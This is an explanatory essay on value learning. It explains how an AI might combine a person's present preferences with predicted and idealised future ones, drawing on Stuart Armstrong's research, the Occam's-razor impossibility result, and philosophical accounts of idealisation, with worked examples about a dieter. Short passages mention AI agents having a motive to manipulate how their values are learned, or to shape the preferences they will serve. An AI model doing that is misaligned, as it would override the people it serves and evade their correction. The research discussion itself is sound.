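# Combining a person's present preferences with their idealised future preferences in value learning

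## The problem of serving a person whose preferences will change

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI infers what a person wants from evidence such as their choices and statements, instead of following a goal that programmers specified in advance. This is difficult when the person's preferences change. What someone wants today may differ from what they will want next year, and both may differ from what they would want if they knew more. To address this, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on estimating a person's later preferences as well as their present ones and combining them, in a series of posts in 2018 and 2019.

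In an example adapted from *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (Armstrong, 2018), a woman on a diet asks an AI assistant to keep bacon out of her weekly order and to refuse even when she pleads for it on a Friday night. She sees herself as a disciplined person who can master a passing weakness. The assistant predicts that dieting will make her miserable, that she will give up as the discomfort mounts, and that she will then come to see herself as someone who lives comfortably with her foibles. Refusing her on Friday would serve her as she is now, while ordering the bacon would serve the person she is about to become. Asking her which she prefers settles little, because her answer depends on when the assistant asks.

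Philosophers have studied this problem in larger decisions, such as whether to become a parent. The essay *Choosing for changing selves I*, on a Cardiff University blog, describes how a person's present values may favour staying childless even though the values they would acquire as a parent favour having the child. Richard Pettigrew's book-length draft *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats such decisions as a matter of aggregating one person's several selves. An AI assistant has a harder version of the problem because it chooses for someone else and its help can affect who that person becomes.

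### What a value learner has to learn

Small errors in a hand-written goal can produce bad results, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. But machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so *What is ambitious value learning?* proposes that the AI learn a utility function from human behaviour and then maximise it. This is ambitious because the AI is meant to do more than imitate people. An AI that copied the dieter would break the diet as often as she does, whereas one that knew what she cared about could do better for her than she does for herself.

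A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For the dieter today, a Friday without bacon might get 70 and a Friday with bacon 40. A year from now, the same two evenings might get 20 and 40. The ranking has flipped, so an AI that maximises today's function will do the opposite of one that maximises next year's.

People do not have utility functions in their heads, so representing their preferences this way needs a defence. Armstrong gave one in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). People whose preferences do not fit a utility function can lose value and gain nothing in return. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with.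 Armstrong argued that such losses push any agent towards a utility function, and will push people harder once they can edit their own minds. He would rather start from a stable function that respects what people want now than let their preferences drift to some stable point that nobody chose.

The defence explains why an AI's goal should take this form, but it does not show that a person's wants already have it. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher at Bayreuth, finds a fallacy in a similar step in welfare economics. She argues that even if rational people ought to have precise preferences, it does not follow that their actual, fuzzy attitudes contain a precise measure of their welfare. The dieter's 70 and 40 therefore depend partly on the choices of whoever designs the measurement. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean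 Utilities*, still describe the AI's task as helping a human to maximise their utility function or functions, but they allow for incomplete preferences, where a person neither ranks one option above another nor regards the two as equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that preferences are an inadequate representation of human values because they leave out the rich meaning those values have for people. Averaging present and future preferences is part of the "preferentist" approach that the paper criticises, so if its criticism is right, better averaging will not solve the problem.

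Meta-preferences are preferences about other preferences. Replying to a reader's comment on his 2018 post, Armstrong distinguished "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". The first two concern the person's body, while the third is a meta-preference because it concerns what the person cares about. An AI that honours the third should reduce the importance it gives to thinness, to zero if necessary, but should not start rewarding weight gain. Meta-preferences matter for change over time because through them a person can already approve or disapprove of who they might become.

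### Present, predicted and idealised preferences

*Present preferences* are what a person wants now, including how they would now answer simple questions they have not yet considered. The definition needs these answers because a person has hardly any of their preferences in mind at a given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong points out that while he concentrates on explaining an idea, he is not thinking about his politics or his taste in music, though he could answer at once if asked. He also counts first reactions to new questions, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. He wants to capture the person's response before anyone has had much chance to influence it.

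*Predicted future preferences* are what the person will come to want, whatever the cause, including good arguments, boredom, illness and advertising. *Idealised preferences* are what the person would want under improved conditions, such as more information or more careful reflection, and they may never become anyone's actual preferences.

For the dieter, all three preferences can differ. Her present preference is for strict refusal, and her predicted future preference is for bacon and no more lectures. Finding her idealised preference requires asking why she wanted to be slim. Armstrong observes that few people want slimness for its own sake; they expect it to make them healthier, happier, better disciplined or higher in status. Suppose that she wanted to be healthier, and that with accurate information she would see that a daily walk and moderate meals would give her most of that benefit.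 Her idealised preference is then for the walk, with bacon on Sundays. By next year she will have changed her mind because she is tired of being hungry, without having learned that the walk and moderate meals would be enough.

Armstrong's notion of a later preference falls between a forecast and an ideal. His AI considers "reasonable futures", which are possible futures where the person's preferences develop in an acceptable way, for example without manipulation. These futures need never happen, provided the AI can estimate what the person would want in them. They can include some deliberate improvement, such as exposure to philosophical thought experiments, and even the first steps of coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But Armstrong also includes the dieter's giving up, which does not come from reflection.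 It is debatable whether giving up under discomfort is an acceptable way for a preference to develop, and what the assistant does on Friday depends on the answer.

### Freezing the present, or obeying a stranger

An AI could avoid forecasting by learning what the person wants today and holding to it. In an earlier post, Armstrong described a simple inconsistent human torn between a short-term and a long-term reward. One reader replied that freezing the present goal is correct by definition, because an agent asked to design a successor will rate most highly one that has the agent's own utility function.

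The argument is sound for an agent that already has a consistent utility function, but a person's present preferences include mistakes about the future. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* (2019), Armstrong imagines someone who wants apples now, will want oranges tomorrow, and wrongly believes they will still want apples. An AI that freezes today's preferences will deliver apples tomorrow to a person who wants oranges. Armstrong takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period of time. Present preferences also have gaps. The dieter may never have thought about liposuction, so her present preferences include no objection to it, though she might firmly object after a little reflection. People also often want room to change their minds, and freezing their preferences would override that present preference.

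The opposite policy is to serve only the preferences the person will eventually have. Armstrong compares the dieter's change of outlook to a loss of faith or a political conversion, where this policy is harder to accept. Suppose an AI can foresee that a devout man will lose his faith in ten years. If it serves only his later preferences, it has no reason to help him keep his religious commitments now, and some reason to let them lapse early. He would regard this as a betrayal, and it is hard to see why he should lose his say over his present life because of a forecast.

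Even a person willing to defer to a later self would have trouble identifying the right one. In *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019), Armstrong considers someone who might one day be poor, and compares what they now want for that situation with what they would want once in it. The later preference is not clearly the genuine one, because the person does not have it now and may never have it, and its content depends on how they become poor. Medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a dubious investment could each leave them with different wants. An AI that influenced how the person became poor would therefore also influence the preferences it was going to serve.

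A discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* raised the same difficulty. As a thought experiment, the essay allows the learner to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and watch what they do. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of value-learning schemes, objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so these tests could not reveal one complete and consistent utility function. The essay's author suggested starting from the person as they are, with their real memories. But that person could still develop different values depending on, for example, which of two convincing arguments they heard first. Wei Dai then proposed first learning from the present person what kind of life they would like to lead while working out their values, and then learning the values themselves only from their later selves in lives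 of that kind. The author worried that this relied on people knowing how they want their lives to go, and Wei Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about that in his own case.

### The averaging proposal

Averaging gives both selves a vote on the content:

U = (1 − λ)·u_present + λ·u_future

Here u_present and u_future are utility functions representing the person's present and future preferences, and U is the function the AI maximises. The future share, λ, is the weight given to u_future, from 0 to 1. The AI considers only present preferences at λ = 0 and only future ones at λ = 1. If both functions use a common scale and λ is 0.2, the later self prevails in a direct conflict only if it cares more than four times as much as the present self. So the believer keeps his observances unless his later self would regret them very strongly.

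To apply the formula, the AI first gathers the person's present preferences and turns them into one utility function, a step known as synthesis. It then needs a description of the future person whose view counts and of the futures that are reasonable. Next, it predicts what the person would want in those futures and builds u_future from the predictions. Finally, it puts the two functions on a common scale, weights them using the future share and adds them to get the goal it will act on.

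The equation is shorthand for Armstrong's idea. In his 2018 post, which contains no λ, the AI averages each value separately. For a value such as "I want to keep slim", it estimates how strongly the person would hold it on each future day, discounts the later days, and takes the expected result across reasonable futures. Armstrong suggests a discount factor of 999/1000 per day, so a day three years away still counts about a third as much as today. Present preferences therefore have little protection, because today is only one day among thousands. Armstrong concludes that the dieter's wish to be slim would receive a low weight.

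Armstrong was worried about the AI's influence before he proposed the averaging. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examined agents that learn their future values while acting on their current ones, and showed when this gives them a motive to manipulate the learning. His 2019 research agenda, the subject of the Future of Life Institute interview, put more emphasis on the present. In it he located a person's preferences, at least for one moment, in the mental models they use to judge outcomes better or worse, and he put most of his effort into combining those judgements. The formula reflects both the earlier worry and the later emphasis by giving present preferences an explicit weight. Armstrong later turned to concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept to situations unlike those in which an AI learned it, which he discussed in AXRP's *Concept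 Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

The proposal leaves three questions open. The first is how to specify the future preferences, since the dieter's forecast self and her well-informed self want different dinners and the AI may misjudge both. The second is how to average. If a person is equally likely to end up passionately for something or indifferent to it, the midpoint is a view that neither later self would hold. The third is whether the averaged goal is still safe. Armstrong's first requirement for an adequate procedure is that it should not lead to disaster by the person's *current* values, and every increase in λ gives more weight to a future self who may not share them.

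## Building a utility function from present preferences

To average a person's present and future preferences, an AI first needs a utility function for the present. Armstrong's procedure builds one for a single person at a single time. The AI collects the person's many small preferences, gives each a weight, adjusts the weights according to the person's meta-preferences, and adds up the weighted preferences. He wants this function to be adequate, even if it is ugly. Elegant theories such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, ignore most of what people value. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he requires that the function avoid disaster and also that any strongly held value strongly affect the result, unless the person's other values strongly conflict with it.

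### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

An AI could try to infer what the dieter wants from what she does. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, usually assumes that people choose the best option available, apart from random mistakes. But the dieter gives in every Friday, so her mistakes are not random. An AI that assumes they are will conclude that she values bacon above her diet on Fridays. It can identify those choices as lapses only if it starts with some information about which of her choices are lapses.

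Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching a person for longer would not help an AI infer their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The person's behaviour in every situation is a policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. Even if the AI knows π perfectly, and so can predict every choice the person will ever make, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. Therefore, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

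When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the dieter wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and always succeeds. In a third, she wants to avoid doing whatever she does and always fails. Each needs a program barely longer than the one for her behaviour alone. The sensible account, in which she wants health and pursues it imperfectly, also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour, in which she wants illness and is systematically bad at getting it. The two are about equally simple, and an AI that picked the second would try to make her ill.

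Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A critic on the LessWrong forum replied that the sensible account could be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. They added that the same reasoning would stop physicists from finding the laws of nature, since a "law" that lists every event also fits the data. Armstrong answered that a couple of bits of information would exclude the absurd pairs he had named, but slightly less absurd ones would remain, and designers who excluded all of those would have specified the right answer by hand. The critic's objection to the conjecture is fair, but the mirror image does not depend on the conjecture and is enough to defeat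 a method that relies on simplicity alone.

The AI therefore needs what the paper calls normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions all the time and largely agree on them. For instance, almost everyone thinks drunk people are less rational. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares this habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent to predict it. People adopt Armstrong's preference stance to find out what someone wants so they can satisfy it. An AI that already predicts the dieter perfectly has no predictive reason to adopt this stance, so designers have to build it in.

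### Looking inside mental models

Armstrong's 2019 agenda rests on his own normative assumption that preferences are found in people's mental models. A *partial preference* compares two imagined situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich or poor. The dieter has one partial preference when she pictures herself slimmer next summer and likes that picture better, and another when she imagines the smell of bacon on Friday and wants it. Armstrong accepts that nothing in nature forces anyone to call these her preferences. The definition avoids the impossibility result because it uses facts about her thinking as well as her behaviour. It also implies that two people who would act identically in every situation could want different things.

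To use these models, the AI must know what they are about, which Armstrong proposes to settle by prediction. If the state of some part of her mind reliably predicts whether there is bacon in the kitchen, the AI can treat it as representing bacon. But there are so many possible combinations of brain activity that the AI could find a contrived one to predict almost anything, so the method also needs limits on which combinations count.

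Asking a question to bring up a person's mental model can create the preference it was meant to find. In Armstrong's example, the dieter has never considered liposuction. She will oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by...", but not if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...". Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, the simple questions that help to define present preferences, are meant to avoid this by drawing each answer from a single mental model. A question that sets off a long chain of reasoning mixes several preferences, which the AI should separate. The AI should discard answers given under conditions such as drugs or brain surgery, which could make a person endorse almost anything. It can ask about strange situations, such as a world where plants are conscious, provided the person answers in an ordinary one. But it should usually give those answers less weight,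 because familiar concepts may no longer apply.

There may be no neutral way to describe liposuction. *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example of the procedure, addresses this problem using an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The AI asks the robot about each comparison in many different phrasings, then records the average strength of its answers and how much they vary. This works if the effects of wording cancel out. If most natural descriptions of liposuction make it sound like cheating, the average will have the same bias. A reader of the toy model raised the related problem that people find it hard to rate things of very different importance on a consistent scale, and may not realise they are doing it badly. An AI that relied on their answers would copy the error.

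### From weights to a policy

Each preference now has a weight, which in the 2018 version runs from 0 to 100. A preference can concern one or more rewards, where a reward is a score for one aspect of life, such as slimness. Its *endorsement* of a reward runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far it favours that reward or rejects it. The AI works out how much each reward matters, then adds the rewards together:

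importance of a reward = max(0, sum of weight × endorsement over all preferences)

U = sum of importance × reward over all rewards

Armstrong's example has a bacon reward and a slimness reward. A dieter who always indulges gets 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, and one who never does gets 0 and 1. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose the dieter's preference "I like eating bacon" has weight 55 and an endorsement of 1 for the bacon reward. "I want to keep slim" has weight 80 and an endorsement of 1 for slimness, and "I'm not worried about my weight" has weight 20 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. Bacon then has an importance of 55, and slimness has an importance of 80 − 20 = 60.

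The max(0, ...) covers cases where people disown a preference more strongly than they hold it. If "I'm not worried about my weight" had weight 100, the weights for slimness would sum to 80 − 100 = −20. Without the floor, the AI might put extra fat in her food even if she could not taste it. With the floor, slimness gets a weight of 0. Someone who wanted to be fat would have a separate preference endorsing the opposite reward, with its own positive weight.

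The assistant can also choose a policy between the two extremes. Suppose that eating bacon only on Fridays would give her 0.3 of the bacon reward and 0.8 of the slimness reward, since one meal a week does little harm. With importances of 55 for bacon and 60 for slimness, always indulging scores 55, never indulging scores 60, and indulging only on Fridays scores 0.3 × 55 + 0.8 × 60 = 64.5. The Friday policy scores highest, so the assistant should order bacon on Fridays only.

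Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in this kind of compromise, because preferences are rarely complete opposites. He suggests that even an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. But summing rewards assumes that enough of one can always make up for a loss of another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, with no common measure. This matters little for bacon, but more for someone choosing between a promise to a dying parent and a career. Armstrong partly allows for incommensurable values by treating preferences about what kind of person to be separately, perhaps combining them with a smooth minimum, which depends mainly on the least-satisfied preference.

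### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

The calculation so far weights the dieter's Friday craving by how strongly she feels it, but she may think it deserves less weight. Meta-preferences endorse or reject other preferences, which raises or lowers their weights. Suppose she holds "short-term wants should count for less" with weight 15, which fully rejects her liking for bacon, and "I want to keep my resolutions" with weight 10, which fully endorses her wish to be slim. Bacon falls from 55 to 40. The wish to be slim rises from 80 to 90, or 70 after the same deduction of 20, and never indulging is now the best policy.

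That is how meta-preferences work in the 2019 version, where each one acts only on preferences at lower levels. The 2018 version allows preferences to refer to one another in circles, so there may be no natural order in which to apply them. Armstrong therefore put all the preferences in every possible order, let each one affect only those after it, and averaged the results. A meta-preference comes before any given preference in half of the orderings, so here each adjustment has half its effect, which gives 47.5 for bacon and 65 for slimness.

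| Policy | Before meta-preferences | 2019 rule | 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always indulge | 55 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Bacon on Fridays only | **64.5** | 68 | **66.25** |
| Never indulge | 60 | **70** | 65 |

The two rules choose different policies for the same woman with the same preferences. Under the 2019 rule, a strong enough meta-preference can remove a preference completely. Under the 2018 rule, a single meta-preference can at most halve it, however strong it is, because it comes too late to have any effect in half of the orderings. Armstrong knows that the procedure contains many such choices, and he hopes they will not matter much because every reasonable version will avoid disaster. This example is consistent with that hope, since the rules disagree only about Friday's dinner.

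Gaps in a person's preferences can matter more. Suppose that liposuction is free and safe, and the AI has never asked her about it. Eating bacon every day and then having surgery gives her both rewards in full and scores 40 + 70 = 110 under the 2019 rule, so the AI will book the operation. Strict dieting would be the better choice only if she had an objection to liposuction with a weight above 40. Whether she has one may depend on how the AI asks. In 2018, Armstrong proposed using the weight she could be expected to give the objection in future, after some reflection.

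The toy model shows how the procedure can fill a gap in preferences. The robot cares less about blue eggs than about red cubes, and its preference between an egg on the floor and an egg on the conveyor belt is so weak that it gets zero weight. This leaves no basis for comparing the belt with anywhere else. The procedure therefore gives positions on the belt the same average value as positions elsewhere. Oddly, some belt positions then get positive scores, although the robot dislikes eggs moving along the belt. Armstrong calls these values ugly and removes them by giving the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. A person with a similar gap in their preferences would need to notice the odd scores before they could object to them.

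People can also have preferences about the procedure, such as wanting the AI to trust their more consistent answers over those that change with a question's wording. Armstrong lets these preferences alter the calculation, but always starts from his standard method, so that a wish for simple values cannot gain weight just because it is itself simple.

### Whether machine learning can extend partial preferences

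A partial preference covers only situations that a person has imagined, while a utility function must rank every possible outcome. Armstrong's agenda therefore groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person hasn't imagined. For example, a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. He wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to do this.

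Wei Dai replied that he did not see how this could be close to possible. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. A machine-learning system trained on his preferences would have no examples of the right answer, because he does not know it himself. He thought people use philosophy to work out what they mean by such ideas, and that an AI might have to learn to do philosophy first.

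Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to it. He thought the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of working out what mental models refer to, and wondered whether partial preferences needed extending to every situation before the AI combined them. The problem is no easier at that step, because he works out what a concept refers to from the features that normally go with it, and strange physical systems can have some of those features without the others. In the toy model, the robot treats a purple object with twenty flat faces as closer to a red cube because it gives weight to sharp edges. Armstrong notes that another robot could equally treat it as closer to a blue egg. If the object were a possible mind, a similar choice of features would decide whether its suffering counted.

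Armstrong's fallback for such cases is caution. When strange objects start to appear, the robot can press a button that stops more from coming. A robot that cares only about filling the bins has no reason to press it, but a cautious robot that loses points whenever a cube leaves the room may do so, because it cannot tell which objects count as cubes. Avoiding situations where a person's concepts fail is sensible while the AI can still do so, but it does not help once the strange minds exist.

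Wei Dai also doubted that people's own meta-preferences could solve the problem. If a philosopher wants the AI to settle his values by careful reflection, learning that wish properly seems to require learning how to do philosophy. He added that many other people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said he would give more weight to ordinary preferences in those cases. He expected the philosopher to see the reasons for the system's result but still find it patchy. That would meet Armstrong's standard of adequacy, though someone who believes in moral truths would have reason to want more.

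### Whether there is a right answer to find

Charlie Steiner, who supports the general project, made a different criticism in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He thought the procedure had too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power outperformed their methods, and he suspected value learning would go the same way. But he did not think prediction alone would be enough. Human values appear in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and an AI that learns only to predict people will tend towards more detailed descriptions. The level of description affects what the AI does in new situations. An AI that models the dieter's health in her own terms might offer her an artificial heart, while one that models it in terms of her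 present organs would try to preserve the old one.

In the discussion, a commenter argued that any very capable AI would have to generalise well anyway. It could find all the plausible extensions of a person's preferences, construct cases where those extensions differ, and ask the person about them. Steiner replied that people give contradictory answers about situations far from their experience, and often have too little time to think about them. The commenter's method would work for finding out whether the dieter minds turkey bacon, but it is much less convincing for the questions that worried Wei Dai, where asking the person only brings back the original uncertainty.

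In a comment on the agenda itself, Steiner made the deeper point that a person is made of atoms and has preferences only relative to some simplified model of that person. Once designers have chosen the model and the learning procedure, Steiner argued, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong largely accepted this, and said it was one reason he wrote of "synthesising" a utility function rather than "learning" one. He preferred to say that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that the AI should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

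If Steiner is right, it makes no sense to ask whether the 2018 or the 2019 rule is more accurate about the dieter's Friday. Designers can still ask whether each rule respects what she cares about strongly and whether she would accept the result. But her acceptance is an unreliable test. Armstrong points out that many people, if an AI told them what they value, would insist on principle that they valued something else. He suggests that if the dieter would object equally to any answer, the AI may as well ignore the objection. If she would object to some answers more than others, the AI has one more preference to weigh.

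## Specifying the idealised future person

An AI that averages present and future preferences needs a second utility function, u_future, and its designers have to decide whose preferences it represents. One candidate is the dieter as she will be next year, but she will hold some of her views only because she is tired of being hungry. Armstrong's concept of reasonable futures allows for the person to improve along the way, but it doesn't specify which improvements count.

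Moral philosophers have worked on that question for much longer. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. The philosophy blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a reason for looking beyond actual attitudes. If a person's disapproval of something were enough to make it wrong for them, they could never be mistaken about it.

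### What can be improved in a person

Giving the person more information is the least controversial way to idealise them. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned it held poison. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes people who need other kinds of improvement. Francene has circular preferences among three holiday cities, which better reasoning would correct. Denny knows $10,000 given to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he will buy a grand piano instead unless he pictures those lives vividly. Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand, but he lacks the self-control to do it. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she did not want this, so idealising her means bringing her wants into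 line with her meta-preferences.

The thirsty man only needs a fact. Once he knows about the poison, his wish for water settles what he should do. Carlsmith points out that most other cases are not like this. Harriet has two conflicting desires, and no further fact about the world decides between them. Whoever imagines an ideal Harriet without the malice has already sided with her meta-preference. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits the philosopher Michael Smith with the related observation that a theory that bases a person's reasons on their desires has no obvious ground for favouring a desire about desires over a stronger ordinary one. An averaging procedure would also count Harriet's meta-preference twice, first by lowering the weight of her malice in the present function and then by removing the malice from the idealised person.

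Different ways of idealising the dieter support different diets. Accurate information about exercise favours moderate meals. More self-control would make the strict diet bearable, while imagining six hungry months more vividly might put her off it altogether.

### Brandt, Railton and Smith

Richard Brandt proposed a modest idealisation. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive or be produced by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant available information to mind at moments when it could affect the desire. Available information is roughly what the science and public evidence of the day support. Nobody may influence the person with rewards, prestige or loaded language. This process might soften the dieter's wish for strictness, because that wish rests on a belief about what makes people healthy.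 It might leave her craving for bacon unchanged, in which case the craving would count as rational, since Brandt accepted that a desire no amount of information can shift is rational in his sense.

Peter Railton's account requires much more of the improved person and uses that person differently. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he takes an actual individual, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full factual information. Railton then considers what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) restates the account as saying that X is good for A if A+ wants A to desire X. A+ must also be free of lapses in instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends.

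Michael Smith added a demand for coherence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that what a person has reason to do in some situation is what they would want themselves to do there if they were fully rational. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires more unified. This can create new desires and remove old ones. Smith also expected fully rational people to converge on wanting the same thing done in the same circumstances. A person's tastes can be part of the circumstances, so the dieter's liking for bacon would still matter. But convergence would leave her idealised self with no values that are distinctively hers. If fully rational people don't converge, though, designers lose Smith's reason for thinking that there is one correct idealisation to aim at.

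An AI would need a version of these accounts that it could compute, or at least approximate. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) compared such accounts with proposals for AI in an article on the LessWrong forum. A commenter there noted that a chess program cannot use an instruction to make "good moves" until someone defines a good move precisely. The commenter thought accounts like Railton's were appealing because they seem to describe something a computer could approximate, and outlined a possible method. The AI would build a model to predict a person's decisions, separating the person's beliefs from what they ultimately value. It would then replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. If the person was about to drink bleach thinking it was water, the model would now predict that they choose water.

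This works only if the AI can tell beliefs and values apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it can't do this from behaviour alone, so specifying the idealised person requires the same normative assumptions as specifying the present one. The commenter also expected an accurate model of a human to be too messy for one clean substitution.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition for one person

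In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, combined several improvements in a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. He meant the proposal for humanity as a whole, but part of it applies to each individual. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

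The AI extrapolates Fred's volition by estimating what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were. It should also extrapolate the company he would keep, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would develop differently. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, sets a higher standard, in which people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments and know themselves perfectly.

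In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to become someone who hates nobody will strengthen as he matures. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how well an extrapolation has gone, though he called them ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. It is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would agree only after extensive education and argument, and long if they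 would find the result incomprehensible.

The dieter's switch to walking and moderate meals is a short-distance extrapolation if she would accept it after reading the evidence. Her volition has spread if her view next year depends on whether a friend joins her diet. It is muddled if she would resent being refused bacon on Friday night but, on Saturday morning, would resent having been given it.

Yudkowsky wanted distance and spread to weaken a "yes" from the extrapolated self much faster than a "no". Suppose that people's incomprehensible far-future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously. He thought this a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. The averaging formula cannot express this difference with a single future share λ, which gives the future self's approval and objections equal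 weight. When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down.

Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for people who help their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to interfere in each other's lives. Yudkowsky did not apply this limit to a genie that could grant a fatal wish. An assistant that orders groceries seems more like the friend than the genie, since the dieter can survive her mistakes and learn from them.

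### Adviser or replacement

The AI can adopt either what the person's improved self wants for itself or what that improved self thinks the actual person should have. This choice changes the preferences that go into the average.

Muehlhauser and Williamson's example is someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the starting time. A fully informed version of this person already knows the time and doesn't want to look it up. An AI that copied the informed version's preferences wouldn't help with the search, whereas an adviser would recommend it. In a later example from Smith, a humiliated squash player wants to hit his opponent in the face. His fully rational self would feel no anger, and would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, he may lash out, so his rational self would advise him to leave.

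The dieter's idealised preference was for a daily walk, moderate meals and bacon on Sundays. An idealised self who replaced her would want this, and would have enough self-control to leave a packet of bacon in the fridge all week. An adviser would know that the actual woman will open the packet on Friday night, finish it and give up the whole plan. The present scores in the table are those she gave earlier to evenings without and with bacon, and the rest are invented.

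| | No bacon in the house | A packet for Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 70 | 40 |
| Improved self as replacement | 40 | 80 |
| Improved self as adviser | 75 | 30 |
| Average with replacement, λ = 0.5 | 55 | **60** |
| Average with adviser, λ = 0.5 | **72.5** | 35 |

With the replacement, the assistant buys the packet whenever λ is above 3/7 (about 0.43), but with the adviser it never does. Designers could therefore agree on every fact about the dieter, every improvement and the value of λ, and still build assistants that make different purchases.

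The adviser is the better choice for an assistant serving someone who has not yet improved, because its recommendations allow for her current weaknesses. But following them can also stop her from improving. If she never keeps bacon in the house, she may never learn to resist it, and the adviser will keep giving the same advice. An adviser who looked further ahead might recommend that she practise resisting it.

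### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Railton's A+ must know what every available life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable, and Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time even when they are fully informed. Each moment therefore has a different improved self, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Choosing the self from one moment looks arbitrary, and combining them all requires a rule for weighing their views against each other.

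Two more objections concern experience. Sobel claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another life. His 2009 article gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has been kissed several times can no longer find out what a different kiss would have been like as their first. To avoid this, the adviser would have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. By then the adviser might have gone mad, or their outlook might be too different from the one they had during each life to judge any of them fairly.

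Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser accustomed to perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. People may feel the same about their own lives after severe brain damage, because they compare their condition with what they have lost. The adviser's verdict could come from the same kind of comparison and be a poor measure of how good the life is for the person living it.

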